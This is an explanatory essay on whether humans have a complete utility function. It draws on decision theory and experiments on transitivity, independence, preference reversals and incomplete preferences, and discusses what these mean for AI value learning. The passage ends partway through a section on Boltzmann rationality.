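# Whether humans have a complete utility function, and why common-sense psychology predicts them without one

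## The claim and the ideas behind it

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. A complete utility function would cover everything a person could face, and all of that person's preferences would follow from it. Economists use utility functions to model choice, and philosophers disagree about whether anything in a human being corresponds to one. In 2021, Charlie Steiner published *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems act as people intend. He argued that people have no complete utility function but still predict each other well.

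Steiner makes the argument in the second post, "Competent Preferences", which compares everyday knowledge of what people want to the ideal gas law, a simple rule that describes gases well under ordinary conditions but isn't a fundamental law of physics. On this view, people know many such rules about one another but have no single theory that covers everything. The comparison combines three claims that a reader could accept or reject separately.

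The most contentious idea is that humans have no complete utility function to find. Steiner doubts that people have "True Values", meaning a unique, privileged set of values inside a person that a careful enough observer would discover. He does not deny that people want things. In an earlier post, *Humans aren't agents - what then for value learning?*, Steiner illustrates the difference with a thermostat that has one temperature sensor and switches the furnace on whenever the reading falls below a set point. Saying that the thermostat wants the house at that temperature predicts its behavior well. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing to clear them, and it behaves as if it wanted only the lower floor at that temperature. Someone who knows all the physical facts about the thermostat has nothing left to discover about which of the two it "really" wanted.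 Steiner holds that the same is true of people. A commenter on the post objected that people, unlike thermostats, can look inward and find their own desires. Steiner replied that introspection is better at producing talk about wants than at producing a utility function over states of the world.

The claim that humans lack a complete utility function is paired with a second claim, that many small regularities in what people want are real and useful. A person who prefers two bananas to one will show it in many settings, and an observer can rely on that preference without a theory of the rest of the person's life. Someone who believed in a complete utility function would also expect these regularities, as parts of it, so finding them does not support either view.

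The remaining claim is that these small rules are enough for good everyday prediction. Steiner calls the success of common-sense prediction impressive, but supports this with familiar experience rather than measurements. How good the predictions are is a question for psychology, and they could be worse than Steiner thinks even if the denial of True Values is correct.

### Value learning and folk psychology

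Steiner was writing about value learning, the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from what they do and say. *New report* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes an abstract by the researcher Nate Soares that explains the motive. A superintelligent machine would act as it was programmed to, which might poorly match what its programmers intended. If people cannot write down what they want, perhaps a machine can learn it from them. One common technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns behaviour that earns more of them. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. As *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out, such methods assume that a person acts effectively to get what they want.

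The post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the version that depends most heavily on a utility function. The machine learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour, then chooses whatever maximises that function's expected value. If the function captured what people care about, the machine could do better for them than they could do for themselves, while a machine that only imitated them could at best match them. For the sake of argument, the post assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what they do.

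Even with those resources, the search has a right answer only if the person has a utility function to find, so the engineering proposal depends on an old question about human nature. A program that must return one utility function will do so even if the person's wants don't determine which one, and the programmers' assumptions will then determine the result. One commenter on the post also worried that data from many simulated lives might not describe any single function, because different life experiences make someone a different person with different values. Steiner's series takes its title from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what one wants once one optimises for it. The law as usually stated presupposes that there is a true target.

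Many researchers make this assumption. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), an approach based on preferences, often called "reward" or "utility", dominates both the theory and practice of AI alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods for adjusting language models to human preferences treat those preferences as if they were uniform and unchanging. Steiner's last post in the series, *Goodhart: Endgame*, states that "there is no human utility function to put inside the AI" and concludes that value learning has to work without one. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* takes a position between these two. It also argues that simple utility functions have misled researchers, but because they hide a rational structure in human values that would let an observer infer some of a person's values from others.

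Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires, habits and character. When a woman takes an umbrella, her husband concludes that she expects rain and wants to stay dry. He can then predict that she will leave it behind if the sky clears. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a closely related method of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The method requires little information. A commenter on *Humans aren't agents - what then for value learning?* gave the example that one can be confident the chess champion Garry Kasparov will beat a randomly chosen player without being able to predict his moves. One only has to know that he wants to win and roughly how skilled he is. One doesn't have to know how he would trade a win against an hour's sleep or a friend's good opinion,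 which a complete utility function would have to include.

### Utility and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Decision theorists usually start from preferences and derive the numbers from them. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), A ⪯ B means that a person finds B at least as good as A. A utility function u represents the person's preferences over a set of options when, for every A and B in the set,

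u(A) ≤ u(B) if and only if A ⪯ B.

Utility here means what it does in contemporary decision theory, a measure of preference rather than of pleasure or self-interest. A person who would rather give to charity than dine lavishly assigns more utility to the gift. Earlier, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill had used the word for pleasure or happiness.

Numbers that record only the order of the options are enough for choices between certainties, but when outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers must also mean something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone about to take a long walk puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities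 of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is better.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what that meaning could be. They considered preferences over lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. If a lottery L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

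EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

Their theorem concerns a person whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
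- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that yields B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as the same gamble with A in place of B.

If the preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the person always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The converse is also true.

The conditions look mild, but people dispute some of their consequences. Continuity, for example, implies that a person would accept a small enough chance of death to gain ten dollars. Many people say they never would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and crossing carries a small chance of death.

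A choice of holidays, also from the encyclopedia, shows how to calculate utilities. A traveller likes Amsterdam least, Cardiff best and Bangkok somewhere in between. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. The traveller takes the ticket when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0. At some value of p in between, the two options are equally good. If that value is 3/4, the ticket has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4. If the traveller were instead indifferent at p = 1/10, Bangkok would be only slightly better than Amsterdam on this scale.

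This procedure depends on each axiom. Completeness ensures that the traveller has an answer to every offer, and transitivity means that those answers form a single order. Continuity guarantees that the point of indifference exists. Independence allows the result to be applied to other gambles that include Bangkok as a prize.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the preferences they describe, much as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. For this reason, the numbers can't be compared between people. Two travellers can agree on every gamble even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. The theorem therefore yields at most a utility function for each person, and someone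 who speaks of "the human utility function", meaning one for all of humanity, needs a further argument about how to combine them.

### A function for all of life and the completeness axiom

The completeness axiom always applies to a particular set of options. An investor who can rank any two portfolios satisfies it for portfolios, and if the other axioms hold there too, the investor has a utility function for portfolios. That function doesn't cover friendship or where to live. A complete utility function needs the axioms to hold over everything at once, including comparisons between very different kinds of good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that a person should be able to compare two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to the age of sixty. If a person neither prefers one of these outcomes nor is indifferent between them, their preferences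 have a gap, and with any such gap, no single utility function can represent all of their preferences.

Whether anyone has such gaps depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, which makes preferences automatically complete if a person must always choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another. This judgement explains the person's choice, but a person may also choose without one. The difference affects how to interpret data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) says that the people whose comparisons are used to train AI systems generally have to name a favourite and cannot report that two options are incomparable. The resulting data look complete because of how the question is asked. The paper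 adds that a fully rational person forced to answer this way can appear less rational than they are.

A different objection, from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that nobody can specify a mathematically complete utility function, because no physically possible computer could list and evaluate every possibility. This is a convincing argument against writing out a table of values. It is a weaker argument against a person having a complete utility function, because a short rule can cover cases that nobody has listed. For example, "more money is better" ranks every sum of money. But human preferences might not follow from any rule of manageable length, or might not be settled at all in cases no one has thought about.

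A reader suggested to Steiner that the complete function could be built from smaller ones, with a utility function for each situation and another for choosing between situations. The reader's example was someone who would eat apples in one environment and Doritos in another. Steiner answered that people do not act like consistent maximisers even within a single environment, so the smaller functions would already have the problem that combining them was meant to solve. Experiments can test whether people are inconsistent in this way.

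### What "having" a utility function can mean

The claim that humans have a utility function may be about people's choices, their brains, or what they would conclude after ideal reflection. The evidence is different in each case.

The claim about people's choices is that they fit the four axioms, at least approximately, so a utility function describes what people do. An economist can then work out the utilities from the choices without knowing what happens in people's heads. Classical economics often used expected utility in this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists the idea among the common assumptions of AI research, and distinguishes it from the idea that a rational agent *should* maximise expected utility. Experiments on choice can test this descriptive claim directly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions in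 many real-life situations. The claim is testable only if there is some limit on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome may include every detail of the circumstances in which a person chose, some utility function will fit any behaviour.

A further claim is that, somewhere in the process that leads to a choice, the brain assigns values to the options on a common scale and picks the highest. Only evidence about the brain's workings can settle whether it does. Even good evidence that people choose as if they had a utility function would not be enough, just as a thrown ball follows a curve that an equation describes although nothing inside the ball solves the equation. The philosophers Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg have all objected to inferring that people have a utility function because one can represent their preferences. They point out that the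 same preferences also allow other representations, including one on which the person fails to maximise expected utility and holds degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg also argue that utilities are poor substitutes for desires as folk psychology understands them. Inconsistent choices would not disprove the claim about the brain either, because a brain could compute values on a common scale and still choose inconsistently if the computation is noisy or the values shift with how the options are presented.

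According to the claim about reflection, people's present preferences are inconsistent and incomplete, but a person who had all the relevant facts and unlimited time to think would arrive at a single utility function, and this function is what the person really values. The "money pump" is one reason to expect reflection to move people some way toward this. Suppose a person finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet prefers A to C. Starting with A, the person should be willing to swap it for B, then swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to exchange C for A, ending up with A again and less money. Somebody who noticed this would have a reason to revise at least one of the three preferences. But the money pump doesn't determine which one to revise, and different revisions lead to different utility functions. Gaps in preference raise a similar difficulty, because there may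 be many consistent ways to fill them. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, hold that rational preferences may have gaps as long as at least one such way exists.

An exchange under *What is ambitious value learning?* addressed the objection that people contradict themselves and so have no true utility function. One participant replied that one could in theory rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Another found this reply as obscure as the phrase it was meant to explain, because much of the ranking would consist of difficult judgement calls, and "best" presupposes a standard for making them that nobody can properly describe. This criticism seems right as far as it goes, because the reply shows that a ranking would yield a utility function but leaves open whether a person's own values determine the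 ranking. No experiment can put someone through ideal reflection, so the evidence on this claim must be indirect, and much of the dispute is about what would count as reflecting well.

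## Whether human choices meet the conditions for a utility function

Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists and economists have tested whether human choices satisfy the axioms by asking people to choose between gambles, choose between job applicants, or allocate budgets. They have run separate experiments on transitivity, independence and completeness. They have also tested an assumption behind the axioms, that a person ranks two options the same way however someone asks about them. They have mostly not tested continuity, because no finite set of choices can contradict it. An experimenter who has not found the point of indifference can always try a smaller probability.

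### Transitivity

Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has intransitive preferences. No utility function u can represent them, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself. Observing one such cycle is weak evidence of intransitive preferences, because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and a momentary lapse could produce a cycle. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) therefore asked each question many times and counted a person as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. Under this definition, the transitivity axiom becomes "weak stochastic transitivity": anyone who usually chooses x over y, and y over z, should usually choose x over z.

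Tversky designed his choices to produce cycles. He had in mind an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. The employer ignores IQ differences of three points or fewer and in those cases hires the more experienced applicant. Suppose Ann has an IQ of 118, Ben 120 and Carl 122, and Ann has the most experience and Carl the least. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Carl on experience, since each pair is only two points apart. But Carl is four points ahead of Ann, so the employer prefers Carl to Ann, which completes a cycle even though each comparison is reasonable.

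The main experiment used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the payoff in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger payoff, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose the better odds. In a preliminary session, eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates showed signs of this pattern. These eight returned once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times in all. Six of them violated weak stochastic transitivity, five by a statistically significant margin in Tversky's analysis. One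 participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent.

Cycles were less common when the gambles differed more in probability. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original set, but only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps in probability. He also asked 36 undergraduates to choose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility, and 15 passed a similar screening. In the later choices of those 15, about 31 per cent of the sets of three applicants formed cycles, compared with the 20 per cent Tversky would have expected from random variation around transitive preferences.

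Tversky also proved that cycles are hard to avoid for anyone who compares options feature by feature. A house buyer might weigh the difference in style, then in location, then in price, and add up the results. With three or more features, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if each difference is weighted in proportion to its size, so that twice the difference counts twice as much. A buyer who treats small differences as negligible breaks this condition. A buyer who gives each house an overall score and compares the scores cannot form a cycle. Tversky pointed out that comparing feature by feature is often easier, because both sides of each comparison are in the same units.

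In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that Tversky's test could not distinguish intransitive preferences from changing ones. Their example is a doctoral adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the closer of two meeting places. She teaches in a different building each day. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over a term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although her ranking is transitive every day.

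Regenwetter and colleagues proposed a "mixture model", in which a person always has some transitive ranking of the options but may move from one ranking to another. The model still limits what an observer could see. If P(x,y) is the probability of choosing x over y, then for any three options

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. A colleague who chose A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, would have a sum of 1.1. No mixture of transitive rankings could produce those choices, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

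The choices of six of Tversky's eight participants fell outside the limits, but chance could easily explain all but one of these violations. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across participants and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated the gamble experiment with 18 unscreened students, updating the payoffs for inflation and adding two sets of gambles, one with equal expected values and one with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One student violated the limits significantly, on both sets of cash gambles. In simulations, the test detected about three-quarters of randomly chosen patterns that the mixture model rules out, so it was strong enough to find violations.

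This is a strong defence of transitivity but a weaker one of utility functions. The mixture model allows a person any of the 120 possible rankings of five gambles, with any probabilities, so a participant who fits it may have transitive preferences at each moment but a different utility function from one moment to the next. The adviser's preferences change with the building she is in, so one function that took her location into account would cover all her choices. Nobody has identified a similar factor that would explain the changes when a student chooses among the same five gambles 20 times. Regenwetter and colleagues also acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

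Other lotteries produce cycles more readily. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 pounds with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 pounds on average. If the lotteries are drawn independently, A pays more than B, B pays more than C, and C pays more than A, each with probability 5/9. Anyone who prefers the lottery that will probably pay more therefore has cyclical preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built pairs of lotteries on this principle. They found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after considering explanations based on random variation around transitive preferences. Researchers still disagree about what causes such violations. Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compared accounts in which people trade off an option's features against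 each other with accounts in which they do not.

Experimenters can produce intransitive choices, but they usually have to design the options carefully. Transitivity is a good approximation for most choices people face.

### Consistency in spending a budget

Economists have also measured how closely a person's choices fit any utility function. Suppose apples cost €1 and pears €2, and a shopper spends €10 on two apples and four pears. The next day the prices are swapped, and she spends €10 on four apples and two pears. The second basket would have cost only €8 on the first day, so she seems to have preferred the one she bought. But the first basket would have cost only €8 on the second day, so she seems to have had the opposite preference then. No utility function on which more fruit is better fits both choices.

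The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions like this one, including those that arise only through a long chain of choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of budget choices satisfies the axiom, some utility function fits them all. He later proposed a score, the critical cost efficiency index, based on how far the budgets must shrink to remove every contradiction. The shopper's contradiction disappears if each €10 budget is reduced to €8, because neither rejected basket then costs less than the budget. Her score is therefore 0.8, and consistent choices score 1. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) gives a more exact interpretation. If someone's choices satisfy the axiom once each budget is shrunk to a fraction e of its size, some utility function ranks each chosen basket above every basket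 costing less than that fraction of what they spent.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel 25 budgets each to divide between two accounts. Each budget appeared as a line on a screen, and its slope determined how many points a participant had to give up in one account to gain a point in the other. Participants were paid for one randomly chosen round, and received the money from only one of its two accounts, each equally likely. The average consistency score was 0.881, meaning that the budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to make a person's choices consistent. Younger, richer and better-educated people scored higher. In an earlier experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 budgets and so had more opportunities to contradict themselves.

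These scores are fairly close to 1, but the test is lenient because any utility function counts, even an absurd one. Someone who always put every point into the first account would score a perfect 1, even though this often means buying the more expensive of two accounts that are equally likely to pay. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image of those choices, in which the two accounts were swapped. The swap should have made no difference, since the accounts were equally likely to pay, but the average score fell to 0.733.

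*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes two other indices of inconsistency. One is based on how much money an exploiter could extract from each contradiction, and the other on the cheapest way to remove all the cycles. Choi and colleagues found similar results whichever index they used.

Some of the inconsistency is probably due to error, such as miscalculating or clicking on the wrong point. Choi and colleagues found that, among households with similar incomes and education, those in which the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. If inconsistent choices only expressed subtler values, it would be harder to explain why the people who made them tended to be poorer. However, the experiment can't show whether people have gaps in their preferences, because participants had to choose a point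 on every line.

### Independence and the Allais paradox

A set of budget choices can satisfy GARP without satisfying the independence axiom, which applies only to choices under risk. Independence requires that if two gambles have a part in common, that part should not affect which of them a person prefers. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. In a common modern version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows:

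| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain to make them rich. Many of the same people prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are almost the same and the prize is five times as large. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If a person who prefers A to B maximises expected utility, then

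u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀,

and subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides gives

0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

If the same person prefers D to C, then

0.90u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.89u₀ + 0.11u₁,

and subtracting 0.89u₀ from both sides gives

0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. As the table shows, A and B give the same prize as each other on tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D. On the remaining eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Someone who obeyed independence would ignore the first 89 tickets and choose either A and C or B and D.

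The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller, hypothetical sums in 1979. They gave 72 people a choice between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Eighty-two per cent chose the certain sum. When Kahneman and Tversky removed the 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options, 83 per cent chose the gamble with the larger prize. Sixty-one per cent made both common choices and so violated independence. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated most of the questions from the 1979 article with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced 94 per cent of the results, though many effects were smaller than in the original.

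But in 2022, Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and judged the paradox fragile. It appeared most reliably with large hypothetical prizes, and when the middle prize was close to the top one. With some probabilities, people tended to violate independence in the opposite direction.

Random error may explain much of a related effect. Kahneman and Tversky found that 80 per cent of respondents preferred 3,000 pounds for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When they divided both probabilities by four, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Under independence, dividing the probabilities leaves the ranking unchanged. But it also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so the same amount of carelessness or indecision affects the second choice more. In 2024, Christina McGranaghan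 and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 900 people online for the sums that would make pairs of options equally good. They found no systematic violation of independence, but the effect returned when the same people chose between gambles.

This explanation does not easily apply to Allais's own gambles, because removing a shared chance of a prize leaves the difference in expected utility unchanged. The paradox is still good evidence that many people give certainty extra weight when the prizes are large, though weaker evidence that they violate independence everywhere. A defender of expected utility could also say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a worse outcome than ordinary bad luck, and should have a lower utility. That may accurately describe how people feel, but each such redescription makes the theory harder to test.

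### Choosing and pricing

The axioms assume that there is a single answer to what a person prefers. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that the answer can depend on the type of question. One of their bets offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two bets have almost the same expected value, $3.95 and $3.94. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth to them. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own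 money in a Las Vegas casino.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result as it applied to economics. They listed ways the psychologists' methods might have produced it, such as weak incentives and confusion about the task, and designed an experiment to rule out as many as they could. Participants still reversed their preferences, and real payments, if anything, made reversals more common.

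A reversal can be another failure of transitivity, in which the person prefers the safe bet to the risky one, the risky one to some sum of money, and that sum to the safe bet. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested for this by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum that lay between the two prices. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved cyclical choices. In about two-thirds, people had overpriced the risky bet. They chose the fixed sum over that bet even though they had priced the bet higher than the sum. The usual explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people focus more on the amounts they could win when they name a price, and more on the probabilities when they choose.

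Slovic (1995) concluded from this and similar work that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than looking up an existing ranking. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence and gives further examples. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. The wording and order of survey questions also change the answers. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. According to Kanwal and Tran, this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain.

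That condition affects how widely Slovic's conclusion applies. The bets in these experiments are unfamiliar and close in value, so a person may well have no settled view of them, but nobody needs to construct a preference for two bananas over one. Plott later suggested that people have consistent preferences but discover them only through practice and feedback, and some experiments find fewer reversals after repeated trading. If Plott is right, people could have a utility function for familiar choices, but a complete one would also have to cover choices that a person makes only once or never.

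### Completeness and incommensurable values

Completeness is the hardest axiom to test from people's choices, because a forced choice doesn't show whether the person had a preference. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise most research on transitivity for relying on forced choices, since people facing a complicated trade-off may be indifferent or have no preference.

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to tell indifference from a gap in preferences. Joseph Raz used it in 1986, and Ruth Chang developed it in later work. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a woman who can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She prefers neither option. To apply the argument, suppose the job abroad pays €500 a year more than she had thought. She prefers this job to the original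 one. If she had been indifferent between staying and going, she should now prefer to go, since anything better than one of two equally good options is better than the other too. But she still has no preference between staying and going, so she was not indifferent before, and her preferences are incomplete.

One objection is that the woman might have a preference but not know it. Chang answers that people sometimes lack a preference even where they are the best authority, such as on which of two drinks tastes better to them. Another objection is that people may fail to respond to small differences, as Tversky's participants did with probabilities. But if the woman is indifferent between staying and each version of the job abroad, yet prefers one version to the other, her indifference is not transitive, and a single utility function cannot represent that either. John Broome has argued that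 such cases are vague, so it may be neither true nor false that emigrating is better. More than one set of utilities would then describe her equally well.

The mathematician Robert Aumann described in 1962 what remains of utility theory without completeness. If a person's preferences meet suitable versions of the other axioms, there is still a utility function that gives x a higher number than y whenever the person prefers x to y. But it also gives different numbers to options that the person does not rank, so nobody can recover the preferences from the numbers alone. Later theorists solved this problem by using a set of utility functions. The person finds x at least as good as y exactly when every function in the set agrees. For the woman who might emigrate, two functions are enough to show how this works:

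| Option | Function that stresses freedom | Function that stresses security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 4 |
| Emigrate | 5 | 7 |
| Emigrate with €500 more | 5.1 | 7.1 |

Both functions rank the better-paid job above the original one, as she does. They rank staying and leaving in opposite orders, which represents her lack of a preference between them. Such a set of functions can represent gaps in preferences exactly and still predict many choices. But the set is not a utility function, and it does not predict what she will do when its functions rank her options differently.

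Experimenters have looked for gaps in people's preferences by letting them avoid making a choice. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) let participants leave the decision between two uncertain prospects to a random device. A person with complete preferences might do this at a single point of indifference, but many participants did it over a range of prospects. They may have had gaps in their preferences, or they may have liked randomising for its own sake. Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked people to rank monetary gambles, allowed them to leave pairs unranked, and based payments on preferences estimated from the rankings. About 40 per cent of participants left some pairs unranked, though not often. When Nielsen and Rigotti forced people to choose, they observed more inconsistencies and reversals. Some apparent violations of the other axioms may therefore come from making people answer questions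 on which they have no preference.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton cite both experiments as evidence that utility functions can only approximate human preferences. They explain the gaps by arguing that human values are partly incommensurable, meaning that they can't always be measured on a common scale. On their account, people judge an option by several standards, such as whether it is beautiful, healthy or honest, and weigh these judgements against each other as far as they can before deciding. The weighing depends on context and sometimes gives no result. A utility function describes the result of this process but not the reasons for the trade-off.

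The experiments are better evidence that people's preferences have gaps than that incommensurable values cause them. The gambles differ only in sums of money and probabilities, so people who leave them unranked may just find them hard to compare. The case for incommensurable values rests mainly on examples such as the woman's choice between freedom and security. Even there, one trade-off may be right for her and she may not have worked it out yet. Her choices cannot rule this out, but completeness requires her to have a preference now, and she does not yet have one.

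### Prospect theory and random error as repairs

Kahneman and Tversky replaced expected utility with a theory that keeps much of its structure. Prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992, assigns values to gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what the person already has. In the revised version, the typical participant valued a gain of x as x^0.88 and a loss of the same size as −2.25x^0.88, so that losing $100 was more than twice as bad as winning $100 was good. A weighting function also replaces probabilities with decision weights. For gains, it is

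w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

The formula gives a 10 per cent probability a weight of 0.186, an 11 per cent probability a weight of 0.195, and a 99 per cent probability a weight of 0.912. Raising a chance of winning from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.009 to its weight, while raising it from 99 per cent to certainty adds 0.088. This is the pattern in the Allais paradox, where the last percentage point before certainty seems to count for much more than any other.

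With these published figures, the theory fits Kahneman and Tversky's own version of the paradox but not the version with millions. Gamble B is worth w(0.10)v(5) + [w(0.99) − w(0.10)]v(1), where v(5) and v(1) are the values of $5 million and $1 million. For a person to choose both A and D, $5 million must be worth between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million. The published curve makes it worth about 4.1 times as much. A flatter curve for very large sums would fit both choices, but then figures estimated from one range of prizes would not apply to another.

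The repair also adds parameters. A simple expected-utility model of monetary gambles may need only one, for the curvature of the utility function. The 1992 version of prospect theory has five: a curvature parameter and a probability-weighting parameter for gains, another two for losses, and one for the extra weight of losses. The modeller must also choose the reference point. If a doctor describes a treatment by how many patients it will save, the natural reference point is that everyone dies, and each survivor is a gain. If the doctor describes it by how many will die, the reference point becomes that everyone lives, and each death is a loss. The theory can then explain why people respond differently to the same facts, but it does so by assigning two values to one outcome, whereas a utility function, as defined earlier, assigns only one.

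Prospect theory does not explain every violation. With a fixed reference point, it implies transitivity, so it cannot explain genuine cycles of preference. It also predicts that people will rank options the same way whether they choose between them or name a price for each, unless the modeller gives each task its own reference point or weights. Nor does it account for gaps in preference, where a person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

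The other common repair keeps the utility function and adds random error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the version that AI researchers use most, known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

exp(β × the expected utility of c).

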